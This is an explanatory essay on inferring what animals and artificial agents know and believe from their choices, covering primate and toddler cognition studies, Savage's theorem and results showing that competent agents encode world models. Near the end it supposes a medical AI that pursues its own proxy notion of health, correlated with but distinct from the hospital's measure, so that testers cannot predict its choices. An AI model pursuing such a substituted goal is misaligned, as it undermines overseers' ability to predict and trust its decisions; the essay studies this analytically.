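Kanzi chose between two cups, so c is 1/2 and the formula gives about 0.008, meaning that roughly one guessing ape in 130 would score 34 or more. Sheba had four hiding places, so c is 1/4, and the sum has only two terms. The probability of exactly seven right is 8 × (1/4)⁷ × (3/4), or 0.00037, and the probability of all eight is (1/4)⁸, or 0.00002. Together they come to about 0.0004, or one guessing ape in 2,600, so her eight trials are better evidence against guessing than Kanzi's 50.

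Both figures are one-sided, meaning they count only scores at least as high as the one observed. Why Evolution Is True calls Kanzi's score highly significant, but a researcher who would have been equally interested in a very low score should double the figure to 0.015. The 0.008 is the probability of a score at least this high if Kanzi was guessing, not the probability that he was guessing.

An animal's habits can change the score expected by chance. If the food is in place i in a fraction fᵢ of trials, and a guessing animal goes there in a fraction qᵢ of trials regardless of where the food is, its expected score is Σ fᵢqᵢ. An animal that always goes left will score 60% if the food is on the left in 30 of 50 trials. When each of n places holds the food equally often, the sum is 1/n whatever the animal's habits, so experimenters balance the hiding places.

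Balancing can also create a problem, because it can let an animal beat chance after forgetting where the food is. *The Evolution of Primate Short-Term Memory* (ManyPrimates, Aguenounon and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which primates watched food go under one of three cups and chose a cup after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. The trials came in blocks of three, and each cup hid the food once per block. An animal that had forgotten where the food was but always avoided the cup that held it on the previous trial would be right on a third of the first trials in a block and half of the second and third. That averages 44%, compared with 33% for guessing. The animals averaged 51% even after 30 seconds. With 421 animals, the gap between 51% and 44% is too large to be luck, so this habit alone does not explain the result, though a smaller sample might not have ruled it out.

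### When more trials do not help

A low probability under guessing counts against guessing and nothing else. To compare two explanations, a researcher needs the ratio of their likelihoods, the probabilities they give the observed score, as with the squirrel and the flowerpots. If an explanation implies that Kanzi is right with probability p on each trial, the likelihood of 34 right and 16 wrong is proportional to

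p³⁴ (1 − p)¹⁶.

Suppose that Kanzi kept track of the pretend juice on 36% of trials and guessed on the rest, so that his overall probability of choosing correctly, p, was 0.68. His score is about 27 times more probable under this assumption than if he guessed on every trial (p = 0.5), and no other value of p makes it more probable.

Suppose instead that on 36% of trials he avoided the cup somebody had just emptied, and on the rest he guessed. He would still choose the right cup with a probability of 0.68, so the likelihood ratio between keeping track and avoiding the emptied cup is exactly 1. If he had been right in 340 of 500 trials, the likelihood ratio against guessing would have risen to about 250 trillion to 1, but the ratio between keeping track and avoiding the emptied cup would still have been 1.

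The score could separate the two explanations only if we had a reason to expect a different lapse rate under each. If an ape following the avoidance rule should be right 95% of the time, a score of 34 out of 50 would be strong evidence against the rule. But nobody knows how often a 43-year-old bonobo should lose concentration, and anyone can make either explanation fit by choosing a lapse rate after seeing the score.

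A new condition can distinguish these explanations in far fewer trials. In the refill trial of the three-cup test, an ape that keeps track of the juice should choose the left cup, and one that avoids the cup most recently tipped out should choose one of the others. If the lapse rate is the same as before and guesses are spread over three cups, the ape that keeps track chooses left on 57% of trials and the ape that avoids the tipped cup does so on 21%. If the ape being tested chose left in 12 of 20 refill trials, keeping track would be about 1,000 times more likely than avoidance, after fewer than half as many trials as Kanzi had.

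### Which trials and which animals to count

An average over all trials can hide learning. Suppose an animal guesses for ten trials, learns which choice is rewarded, and then gets 27 of the next 30 right. It will score about 80% overall, which is very unlikely by guessing, even though it knew nothing when the test began. Its first trials would show this. But an animal choosing between two options has a 50% chance of guessing right on its first trial, and even four guessing animals have a one-in-16 chance of all being right. First-trial analysis therefore works best with larger groups.

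Researchers can run many trials per animal if they leave choices unrewarded, as the experimenters did with Kanzi. But the animal may stop trying, so they usually have to mix in rewarded trials. Rewards also do less harm in some tasks, such as the ManyPrimates test. A correct choice there earned food, but the food's location kept changing, so the reward on one trial was a poor guide to the next. Animals could still learn from the rewards how such games work. The odds of choosing correctly were about 1.3 times as high for animals that had done similar tasks before, with an uncertainty range from almost no advantage to 1.6 times.

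A group average can hide differences between individuals. The 51% average that ManyPrimates and colleagues found after 30 seconds could mean that every animal remembered the place on about a quarter of its trials and guessed on the rest, or that about a quarter of the animals always remembered and the others always guessed. Only individual scores could distinguish these possibilities, and each animal had just 3 to 12 trials at each delay. When the researchers split each animal's trials in half, the two halves correlated at 0.62, which is adequate for comparing large groups but poor for ranking individuals.

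Testing a single animal over many trials avoids the averaging problem and can show that at least one member of the species has an ability, but not how common that ability is. Pooling three animals' trials as if each trial came from a different animal makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Readers also need to know how many animals took the test. With eight trials and four hiding places, an animal has to be right five times for its score to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. A guesser manages this about 2.7% of the time. If seven guessers take the test, the probability that at least one passes is

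1 − (1 − 0.027)⁷ ≈ 0.18.

A paper would look convincing if it described only the one animal that passed by luck. Kuhlmeier and colleagues reported results for all seven of their chimpanzees, so readers can check whether luck explains why three passed the first outdoor test. A chimpanzee that guessed on all 20 trials would have about a 4% chance of passing. If all seven guessed, three or more would pass in about one of every 500 experiments, so luck is a poor explanation for this result.

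Reporting only the animals that pass also exaggerates how well they do. An animal whose true success rate is 40% will pass an eight-trial test about one time in six, and its score when it passes will be at least 62.5%. The same thing happens when journals publish mostly positive studies. Altschul, Beran and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research*, warn that reviews which combine published results therefore overestimate effects. They also point out that many studies use the same few animals. The great apes at one centre in Leipzig Zoo appeared in about 250 peer-reviewed studies between 2006 and 2016. These studies are not independent samples of apes, and what an ape learned in one study may affect its score in the next.

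### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

Suppose an ape understands a scale model but pays attention on only half of its trials and guesses on the others. It will be right 62.5% of the time, and in eight trials it has about a 65% chance of making the five correct choices it needs to pass. An ape that always guesses has a 2.7% chance. A pass therefore favours understanding by 24 to 1 (0.65/0.027), but a failure favours a lack of understanding by only about 3 to 1 (0.97/0.35). If there is also an even chance that the ape has no interest in juice that day and guesses on every trial, a pass still favours understanding by 12 to 1, but a failure favours a lack of it by only 1.5 to 1.

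Psychologists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it on a particular occasion. A competent animal can perform poorly because of low motivation, poor attention, a habit of movement or an unsuitable task. Someone who believes the animal has the ability can always explain a poor score in one of these ways, so these explanations need testing as much as the original claim.

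One way to decide what a score shows is to add a condition that demands everything the test does except the ability in question. After Bobby failed to find the soda can, he passed a memory check of this kind. That left two main explanations for his failure, that he didn't connect the model with the room and that he had a habit of searching under the blue tub.

Errors can help with the second. When Kuhlmeier and colleagues moved the outdoor toys between trials, Darrell and Kermit each started in the same corner on six of eight trials, and each was right four times, one short of passing. The juice was in that corner only twice, so each chimpanzee must have been right both times it went elsewhere. A guesser with the same habit would do this about one time in 17, and two such guessers about one time in 280. Patterns like this are easy to find when one looks for them, so this one deserves less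 weight than if it had been predicted, but it suggests that both chimpanzees knew more than their scores indicated. Their later success, when a mistake meant losing the juice, also suggests this.

Another way is to remove the suspected obstacle and see what else improves. Two-year-olds tend to do badly when they have to tell a container that certainly holds a reward from one that only might. They did better in a modified task with four containers, which suggested that the older versions had masked their ability. *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?* (2026) repeated the modified task and found the same improvement. But the same modifications did not improve children's scores on a simpler task with three containers, and with more trials on the four-container task, their scores came back into line with those from the older versions. If the modifications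 had uncovered a hidden ability, children should have improved on the simpler task too.

### ManyBabies 2

Some researchers have concluded, largely from where infants look, that infants track other people's false beliefs. Attempts to repeat those studies have had mixed results. The ManyBabies 2 consortium therefore tested something more basic, whether toddlers expect a person who knows where something is to act differently from one who does not. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

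*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the participants, gives the details. Laboratories showed everyone the same cartoon, in which one character chases another. The fleeing character runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box at one of its two exits. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and an eye tracker records which exit the viewer watches. In pilot studies, toddlers spent about 70% of this looking time on the exit where the chaser was due to come out, and adults about 75%.

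In the test films, the fleeing character hid in one box and then moved to the other. The chaser either saw the move or was away the whole time. A viewer who takes account of what the chaser knows should look more towards the correct exit when the chaser saw the move than when it was away. The main comparison used only each viewer's first test film, so that the second film could not affect the result.

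Adults behaved as predicted. Toddlers looked mainly towards the fleeing character's real location whether or not the chaser had seen the move, and they did so considerably more when the chaser had *not* seen it, which is the opposite of the prediction. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or had it but could not show it in this task.

The consortium had warned before collecting data that a negative result would be hard to interpret. It had chosen a complicated plot so that later studies could compare the results with those from films about false beliefs, and a simpler plot might suit toddlers better. The adults' success is only partial evidence that the plot was clear enough, since adults can follow plots that toddlers cannot. The laboratories also excluded 288 of the 809 toddlers they tested, so the final sample may have been more attentive than toddlers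 usually are.

The reversed difference suggests that toddlers did not ignore the chaser entirely, because then they should have reacted to both films in the same way. But they need not have been thinking about what the chaser knew. While the chaser was away, the fleeing character was the only thing moving, and toddlers may simply have followed it more closely. A sample of 521 makes chance a less likely explanation of such a difference, but it doesn't help us choose between explanations that predict it.

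### ManyPrimates

The primates in the three-cup test belonged to 41 species and lived at 29 sites in 13 countries. They chose correctly on 76% of trials with no delay, 55% after 15 seconds and 51% after 30. If an animal either knows the answer or guesses, the share of trials on which it knows is

k = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is its score and c the chance level. This gives 64%, 33% and 27%. Even with no delay, then, the animals behaved as if they were guessing on more than a third of trials. They may have missed the hiding, lost interest or gone to a favourite cup. An animal that fails after 30 seconds has not necessarily forgotten anything, and the fair comparison is with its own score at no delay.

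The animals might have smelled the food, which was under the cup when they chose, or picked up an unconscious cue from the experimenter, who looked down while pushing the cups forward but knew where the food was. Neither the smell nor such a cue should fade in half a minute, so neither easily explains the fall from 76% to 51%. Either could still have contributed to the 18 points by which the animals beat chance after 30 seconds.

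ManyPrimates and colleagues found that closely related species had similar scores. Apes did best, then the monkeys of Africa and Asia, then lemurs and the monkeys of the Americas, though individual scores overlapped a great deal. The researchers had invited colleagues to propose features of a species' way of life that might predict its memory, such as group size or the variety of its diet. None of the nine resulting models improved on one that used only the family tree.

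Some of the difference between species may have little to do with how long they remember. Animals did better when the cups were farther apart, and the animals tested with widely spaced cups were mostly great apes. The analysis of the family tree did not adjust for spacing or for experience with similar tasks. Testing the same animals with both wide and narrow spacing would show how much spacing matters.

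The effect of delay is better supported. It had already appeared in a pilot study of 176 primates from 12 species, which Altschul and colleagues describe, and in smaller experiments before that. The 2022 analysis includes the pilot animals, so the two ManyPrimates results are not independent, but it extends the finding to 29 more species. The researchers had also registered a prediction, before looking at the data, that memory would get worse with age, but older animals did slightly better.

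## Recovering an agent's beliefs from its choices

A squirrel that picks the right pot eight times in ten probably knows something about where the nut is, but we can't tell from its score how sure it is. It may be certain that the nut is under the pot it picks, or think that pot is only slightly more likely than the others. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers have worked out ways to infer such beliefs, as probabilities, from an agent's choices. This is difficult mainly because a choice depends on what the agent wants as well as on what it believes.

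### Separating belief from preference

Suppose the squirrel can search only one of two pots. Either there is a walnut under the left pot or there is a peanut under the right one. The squirrel goes left. It may think the two cases equally likely and value a walnut twice as much as a peanut. The expected value of each pot, which is the probability of finding the food times the food's value, is then

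left: 1/2 × 2 = 1, right: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

Or the squirrel may value the two foods equally and think the food twice as likely to be on the left:

left: 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, right: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

Either way, the left pot is worth twice as much to the squirrel as the right one. So a single choice cannot separate belief from preference, even if the observer can measure how strongly the squirrel favors the left pot.

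Different combinations of beliefs and values can always explain the same choices. We can choose a positive number for each possible situation, multiply the situation's probability by it, and divide the value of everything the agent could get in that situation by it. Once we rescale the probabilities to add up to one, the agent will rank its options exactly as before. So, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions.

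One useful assumption is that a food's value does not depend on where it is. The experimenter can then swap the foods, so that the peanut would be on the left and the walnut on the right. A squirrel that went left because it likes walnuts should now go right, while one that went left because it expected food there should still go left.

With more trials, the experimenter can measure both. Let o be the squirrel's odds that the food is on the left, and let v be how many times as much it values a walnut as a peanut. To the squirrel, the left pot is worth o × v times as much as the right one before the swap and o/v times as much afterwards. To measure these ratios, the experimenter can make the left pot release its food only part of the time, let the squirrel learn how often, and find the release rate at which it switches to the right pot. If it switches when the left pot releases its food one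 time in six before the swap and two times in three after it, the ratios are 6 and 1.5. Multiplying them gives o² = 9, and dividing them gives v² = 4. The squirrel therefore treats the food as three times as likely to be on the left as on the right, and values a walnut twice as much as a peanut.

This works only if the hidden facts stay fixed while the rewards change. If the experimenter tends to put walnuts on the side that is usually empty, the swap is evidence about where the food is and may change the squirrel's beliefs. The assumption about value also fails if the left pot stands in the open, where a hawk might see the squirrel. Food there is worth less to the squirrel, so the calculated odds will reflect its fear as well as its beliefs. The experimenter could measure the fear separately by letting the squirrel see which pot holds the food.

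The chimpanzees' choice between a certain half grape and a possible whole one was the reverse of this design, with fixed rewards and varying odds. A preference for safe rewards could explain why a chimpanzee took the half grape, but not why it did so more often when the whole grape could be in either of two cups.

Some choices reveal neither beliefs nor wants. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than another for finding cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese and one that wanders at random look the same. They conclude that nobody can objectively measure how far an agent pursues a goal. The example alone does not justify such a strong conclusion, since putting cheese in the maze would let an observer tell the two mice apart. Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder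 to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and each possibility requires a different test.

### Savage's theorem

Observers can infer an agent's values from its choices fairly easily if the agent knows the odds of every gamble it faces. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if such an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is. The conditions, as Levine lists them, are that the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, small changes in the odds do not abruptly reverse its preferences, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change how the agent ranks them.

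In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage dealt with the harder case, in which nobody supplies the odds. He described an act as a list of what the agent would get in each possible state of the world. Going left, for example, yields a walnut if the food is on the left and nothing if it is on the right. Savage assumed that the agent can rank all such acts consistently, including imaginary ones. If two acts have the same result in some states, only the other states should affect which act the agent prefers. How much the agent likes an outcome should not depend on the state in which it gets that outcome. If it would rather bet on rain than on snow for a small prize, it should also do so for a large one. Savage also assumed a few technical conditions.

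From these assumptions it follows that the agent acts as if it had a probability P(s) for each state s and a utility u for each outcome, and always preferred the act with the highest

Σ P(s) × u(outcome of the act in s).

The probabilities are unique, and so is the utility scale apart from its zero point and unit. This solves the problem of the two pots only if outcomes are worth the same in every state. The economist Robert Aumann objected to that assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation may prefer to bet on her survival because the money would mean little to him if she died, not because he thinks she will probably live.

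The theorem also doesn't establish whether the beliefs are accurate or whether the agent has learned anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts entirely at random. Experimenters also never see an agent's complete ranking, because a choice reveals only which of the available options the agent liked best.

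### Inverse rational control

Animals in the wild make a series of choices, and their beliefs change as they look, wait and move. Zhengwei Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, used a method called inverse rational control to infer changing beliefs like these. The method assumes that the agent acts rationally given its own, possibly mistaken, understanding of the task. The researcher then looks for the understanding, costs and rewards that would make the recorded actions most probable.

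The search works by trial and improvement. The researcher picks a set of assumptions θ that the agent might hold, such as how quickly food reappears and how tiring it is to walk. From θ and the recorded observations, the researcher calculates what the agent would believe at each moment, b(t), and what the best policy would be for an agent with those beliefs and costs. The fit of θ is the log-likelihood of the recorded actions a(t),

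L(θ) = Σ log P(a(t) | b(t), θ),

and the researcher adjusts θ until the fit stops improving. The best θ also yields an estimate of what the agent believed at each moment.

A long record of choices can separate what an agent believes from how much it minds effort. Suppose a squirrel has emptied a pot that somebody refills at random moments, and it checks the pot as soon as the expected gain exceeds the effort. If it thinks the chance of a refill is 10% a minute, it expects a nut after five minutes with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so it will check then if the effort is equivalent to 0.41 nuts. A second squirrel that thinks the chance is 20% a minute will also check after five minutes if the effort is equivalent to 0.67 nuts. The two squirrels behave identically until the experimenter switches to nuts of half the value. The first squirrel then waits about 16 minutes, while the second never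 checks because the effort outweighs the value of the nut.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents that foraged at two boxes. Food appeared in the boxes and vanished at random, and the agents had only unreliable cues to whether it was there. Moving between the boxes and opening them carried penalties. The agents performed below the best possible level because some of their assumptions about the task were wrong. The researchers had chosen those assumptions, so they could compare them with the ones the method recovered, and the two agreed well.

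The simulation shows that the method works when the agent acts rationally given its own beliefs and costs, as the simulated agents were designed to do. But an animal may forget, plan badly or act from habit. The method would still return a best fit, but these lapses would appear as odd beliefs or costs. A researcher should therefore check whether the fitted beliefs also predict what the animal does after the rewards change.

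### Giving the agent its goals

Another way to avoid the confound is to choose the agent's goal. An observer can't do this with a squirrel, but many artificial agents accept a goal as an input and act on it. Richens and colleagues prove that if such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, it must have learned how its environment works, and an observer can use its policy to recover what it has learned. Ordinary planning derives behaviour from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the model and the behaviour, whereas Richens and colleagues infer the model from the goal and the behaviour.

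They assume a simple environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The chances that an action leads from the current state to each possible next one (its transition probabilities) are fixed and do not depend on anything that happened earlier. The agent's policy is deterministic, so it always does the same thing given the same history and goal.

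A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice among several such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n,

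P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

For example, if the best possible robot would succeed half the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 45% of the time. The proof requires only this level of competence, not the consistent preferences over all possible acts that Savage's theorem requires.

### Finding where the choice switches

A hypothetical robot pushes a flowerpot towards the edge of a shelf. Each push knocks the pot off with probability P = 0.3, and the robot can always return it to its starting position. To find out what the robot has learned about P, a tester gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and then pushes the pot 50 times with at most k falls, or if it raises its right arm and then pushes the pot 50 times with more than k falls.

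The robot cannot influence how often the pot falls, and the time it takes to put the pot back does not matter because the goal has no time limit. It can only pick the more likely option. Its first movement shows which one it has picked, so the tester does not have to wait for the 50 pushes.

A competent robot raises its right arm when k is small, because the pot will almost certainly fall more than k times, and its left arm when k is large. It switches near the middle of the distribution. The pot falls more than 14 times with probability 0.55, and at most 15 times with probability 0.57, so a perfect robot raises its right arm at k = 14 and its left at k = 15. Richens and colleagues subtract half a step from the switch point and divide by the number of tries, which gives (15 − 1/2)/50 = 0.29. Repeating the procedure for each state, action and possible next state gives all the transition probabilities.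 The tester can find each switch point in about six questions instead of 50 by starting with k in the middle and halving the range after each answer.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but there is a limit to how far off it can be. It may pick an option only if that option's probability is at least 1 − δ times the other's. The two probabilities add up to one, so the option it picks must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For N tries, the number of falls has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1 − P)). Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the chance of being t or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. Combining the two conditions shows that the switch must come within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. Each try counts as two steps of the goal and the first movement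 as one more, so n = 2N + 1, and the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0, this is about 0.065. The table gives results for the same pot and less competent robots.

| Failure rate δ | Values of k at which the robot may switch | Estimate of P | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.29 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 14 or 15 | 0.27 or 0.29 | 0.072 |
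| 0.5 | 14 to 16 | 0.27 to 0.31 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 11 to 19 | 0.21 to 0.37 | 0.205 |

Even if a robot succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (a failure rate of 0.9), we can roughly estimate from its choices how likely the pot is to fall. If the failure rate stays at 0.9 as its goals get longer, we can make the estimate as accurate as we like.

Long goals also make it easier to separate belief from preference. Suppose the robot likes raising its left arm and so treats any option on the left as worth twice as much. It will then switch at k = 14, which lowers the estimate only from 0.29 to 0.27. With a single push, the same preference would make it bet against a fall whenever P was below 2/3. The bias shrinks because, over many pushes, a small change in k greatly changes how likely one option is relative to the other. Adding pushes will not help, however, if the robot ignores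 the stated goal and pursues another.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the pot falls once in a thousand pushes, the error with n = 101 and δ = 0 can reach 0.0045, more than four times the true value. An agent can therefore be excellent at goals of this depth without having learned about rare events.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound becomes useless when n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method could do better from the agent's policy alone. Even if the agent is perfect at every goal it has to reach immediately after its first action, an observer can only conclude that a transition probability lies between 0 and 1.

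The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so the agent's choices are consistent with every possible value of P. In more ordinary environments, choices do reveal something. If a robot that wants the pot to fall pushes it with its left arm rather than its right, the left arm must work at least as well. But the robot might need only a list of the best action for each result, and such a list does not contain the probabilities.

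Most of the animal tests involved a single choice of this kind. A tester can learn more from one-step choices by adding a gamble with known odds, as in the test where the left pot gave a reward only part of the time. If the robot would rather bet that the pot will fall than enter a lottery with a one-in-four chance of winning, but doesn't prefer the bet when the lottery's odds are one in three, it is treating P as between 0.25 and 0.33. The lottery gives the tester a scale for measuring P, which the repeated pushes provide in the long goals.

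### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. This version compares a run of successes with a run of failures. In the flowerpot example, a push causes a fall with probability 0.3, so three pushes in a row without a fall have probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, and four have probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. An agent that prefers three pushes without a fall to one fall, and one fall to four pushes without a fall, must put the probability of a fall between about 0.28 and 0.32.

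The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For the most experienced agents, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of up to ten repetitions and 0.034 with up to 50. Longer goals brought little further improvement. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, the error stayed near 0.16 however long the goals were, probably because these agents had learned the environment badly and longer goals can't recover knowledge an agent lacks.

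Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition of a limited failure rate on every goal. The procedure still worked as long as the average failure rate was low. This matters in practice because real agents tend to be good at many tasks and very bad at a few.

Richens and colleagues built an explicit world model into each agent. The recovery procedure had no access to this model and used only the agent's choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the procedure can find a model that exists. It is not evidence that agents without a built-in model develop one, a claim that only the proof supports.

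### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that the policy encodes how the environment works, but not that the agent plans with this information, for instance by trying out actions in its head as Craik imagined. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. Suppose a programmer writes a lookup table that lists the correct first movement for every question about the flowerpot, with "right arm" for each k up to 14 and "left arm" from 15 on. The tester will recover P = 0.29 from the table, though nothing in it predicts what a push will do.

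Such a table is feasible for the questions the proof uses. With 20 states and five actions there are at most 2,000 transition probabilities, and 50 questions about each make 100,000 entries. A table for every goal of depth 101 would be impossibly large, so broad competence is much better evidence against a table than the recovered probabilities are. The agent contains the information either way, but finding out what form it takes requires looking inside the agent.

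Failure is again weaker evidence than success, because an agent with an accurate world model could still do badly if it makes planning mistakes. The theorem then guarantees nothing about what a tester could recover. The tester also has to know that the agent is competent. To measure δ, the tester has to know how well the best possible agent would do, which usually requires already knowing the transition probabilities. In that case, the tester can use the procedure only to check whether the agent knows them too.

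If the tester does not know how the environment works, the same procedure can still recover the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true. Richens and colleagues show that this works if the agent is merely competent *by its own lights*, meaning that it would fail at a rate of at most δ if the world were as it believes. A robot that wrongly thinks the pot falls half the time will switch near k = 25. This version comes closest to what Savage wanted, and it requires far less consistency. But it assumes that the agent has a world model, so it cannot be used to prove that the agent has one.

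### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If the robot randomises, the tester checks which arm it raises more often at each k. The failure rate must be below one half, because a robot that always tosses a coin picks the better option half the time, and so achieves at least half the best possible success rate but reveals nothing about P. Below that limit, the estimate still improves as the goals get longer, but the guarantee is looser. For 50 pushes with P = 0.3 and δ = 0, the bound rises from 0.065 to about 0.11.

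More surprisingly, the result extends to partial observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that cannot see where the pot is or whether it has fallen must still know P to be competent at these goals. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to what really happens, not to what the agent sees. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required pushes, so only its first decision, about which outcome to bet on, requires knowledge.

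This makes the result weaker than its title suggests. It shows that the agent knows the transition probabilities, but not that it can keep track of where it is. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent that observed the same thing everywhere could achieve them perfectly without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes notes this, and adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. An animal that has to find food before dark faces this kind of time limit.

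Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less capable than Richens and colleagues assumed. It only needs to handle choices between two sequences of steps, such as a run of falls and a run of misses. There are far fewer goals of this kind, and for a deterministic agent the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer, roughly as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows much less than the result above, though it sounds like an earlier version of it. A regulator here is anything that responds to disturbances to keep some outcome as steady as possible. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that such a regulator must have a deterministic policy, one that always responds to the same state in the same way.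 Conant and Ashby count this pattern of responses as a model of the system.

But the pattern may be the same response to everything. For example, a brick that holds a flowerpot in place in every wind would count as a model of the weather under the theorem. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a good regulator could predict what the system will do next, as an agent with a world model could. The newer theorem avoids this problem because it assumes success at many different goals, which no fixed response could achieve, and because the transition probabilities it recovers are enough to simulate the environment.

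### New goals and new environments

An agent that can achieve new goals in a familiar environment may still fail when the environment changes. In Levine's example, someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns up the air conditioner, and the room gets even colder. An agent that kept the room comfortable however people rewired the system would have to know what each device does.

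Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt made this idea precise in 2024. Their agent makes decisions in an environment that the tester keeps altering by fixing or changing variables, or hiding some from the agent. The agent knows which change is in force, and the tester knows what counts as success. If the agent does nearly as well as possible after every change, the tester can work out from its choices an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. If the agent is perfect, the tester can recover the model exactly, apart from rare cases such as when effects cancel out completely.

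The method again looks for the point at which the choice switches. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. The tester sets the probability of the condition, α, and raises it gradually. Suppose one treatment works only on patients with the condition and the other only on patients without it. If the agent switches at α = 0.4, it treats the two as equally good there, so

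0.4 × (cure rate of the first) = 0.6 × (cure rate of the second),

and it must consider the first treatment 1.5 times as effective on the patients it suits. One switch yields only this ratio, so the tester has to combine many of them to find the actual rates.

Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than achieving new goals. Suppose an environment has two variables that usually change together, such as whether a lamp is on and whether a room is warm. An agent can plan in that environment if it knows only how its actions affect the pair. But to adapt when somebody replaces the bulb with one that gives off no heat, it also has to know whether the lamp was warming the room. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities are usually consistent with either variable causing the other, so recovering them does not show whether the agent knows which causes which.

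### Predicting choices in new settings

A tester who has watched an agent in only one environment may not be able to tell what the agent believes about other environments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much the tester can still predict under assumptions that favour the tester. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and always chooses the best option according to that model, that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the observed environment, and that the tester can observe how well each decision turned out by the agent's own standard.

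Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps one of these two types, and B helps both. Each treatment also helps one of the other three types, so B is better overall, helping three types to A's two. The hospital now gives everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. Which treatment will the AI choose?

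Nothing changes for the two types whose blood pressure was already good. The records don't show how the treatments work on the other three types once their blood pressure is good, so B could help from two to all five types, and A from one to four. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the records equally well. In one, B helps four types and A helps one, and in the other, B helps two and A helps four. The AI may have learned either model, and we cannot tell which from its past choices.

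The tester can still put limits on the AI's beliefs. The AI must believe that B's advantage over A is between 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4 and 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8. Without any records, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The limits are tighter if the new condition was more common in the old environment. If 90% of patients had had good blood pressure from the start, and B had helped all of them and A had helped half, then under the new drug B would help at least 90% of all patients and A at most 55%, so the tester could be sure that the AI would choose B.

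Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are the best possible for a change of this kind, so better analysis of the same records would not improve them. More varied records would tighten the limits, because each additional environment in which the AI's beliefs are known to be correct rules out some of the causal models. If the tester knows that something about the patients has changed but not what, the tester cannot rule out any decision.

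Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its choices, even in the familiar environment. By one definition, a decision is fair if it would have turned out equally well for the same person had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues show that any record of an AI's behaviour is compatible with it believing its decisions are fair in this sense. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the levels of unfairness it might perceive, given its behaviour, always span a range of width 1. Choices do constrain beliefs about harm, defined as how much better off a person would have been with a different decision, but usually not to a single value.

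All these limits assume that the tester knows what the AI is trying to achieve. The AI may instead have learned to pursue its own notion of health, which is only correlated with the measure in the hospital's records. If its notion also indicates good health in at least 90% of the cases where the hospital's measure does, the advantage of B over A can lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.82. If the tester doesn't know how the AI's notion relates to the hospital's measure, the range is again −1 to 1, and the AI's past choices don't help the tester predict which treatment it will pick.

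## Running such tests on artificial agents and language models

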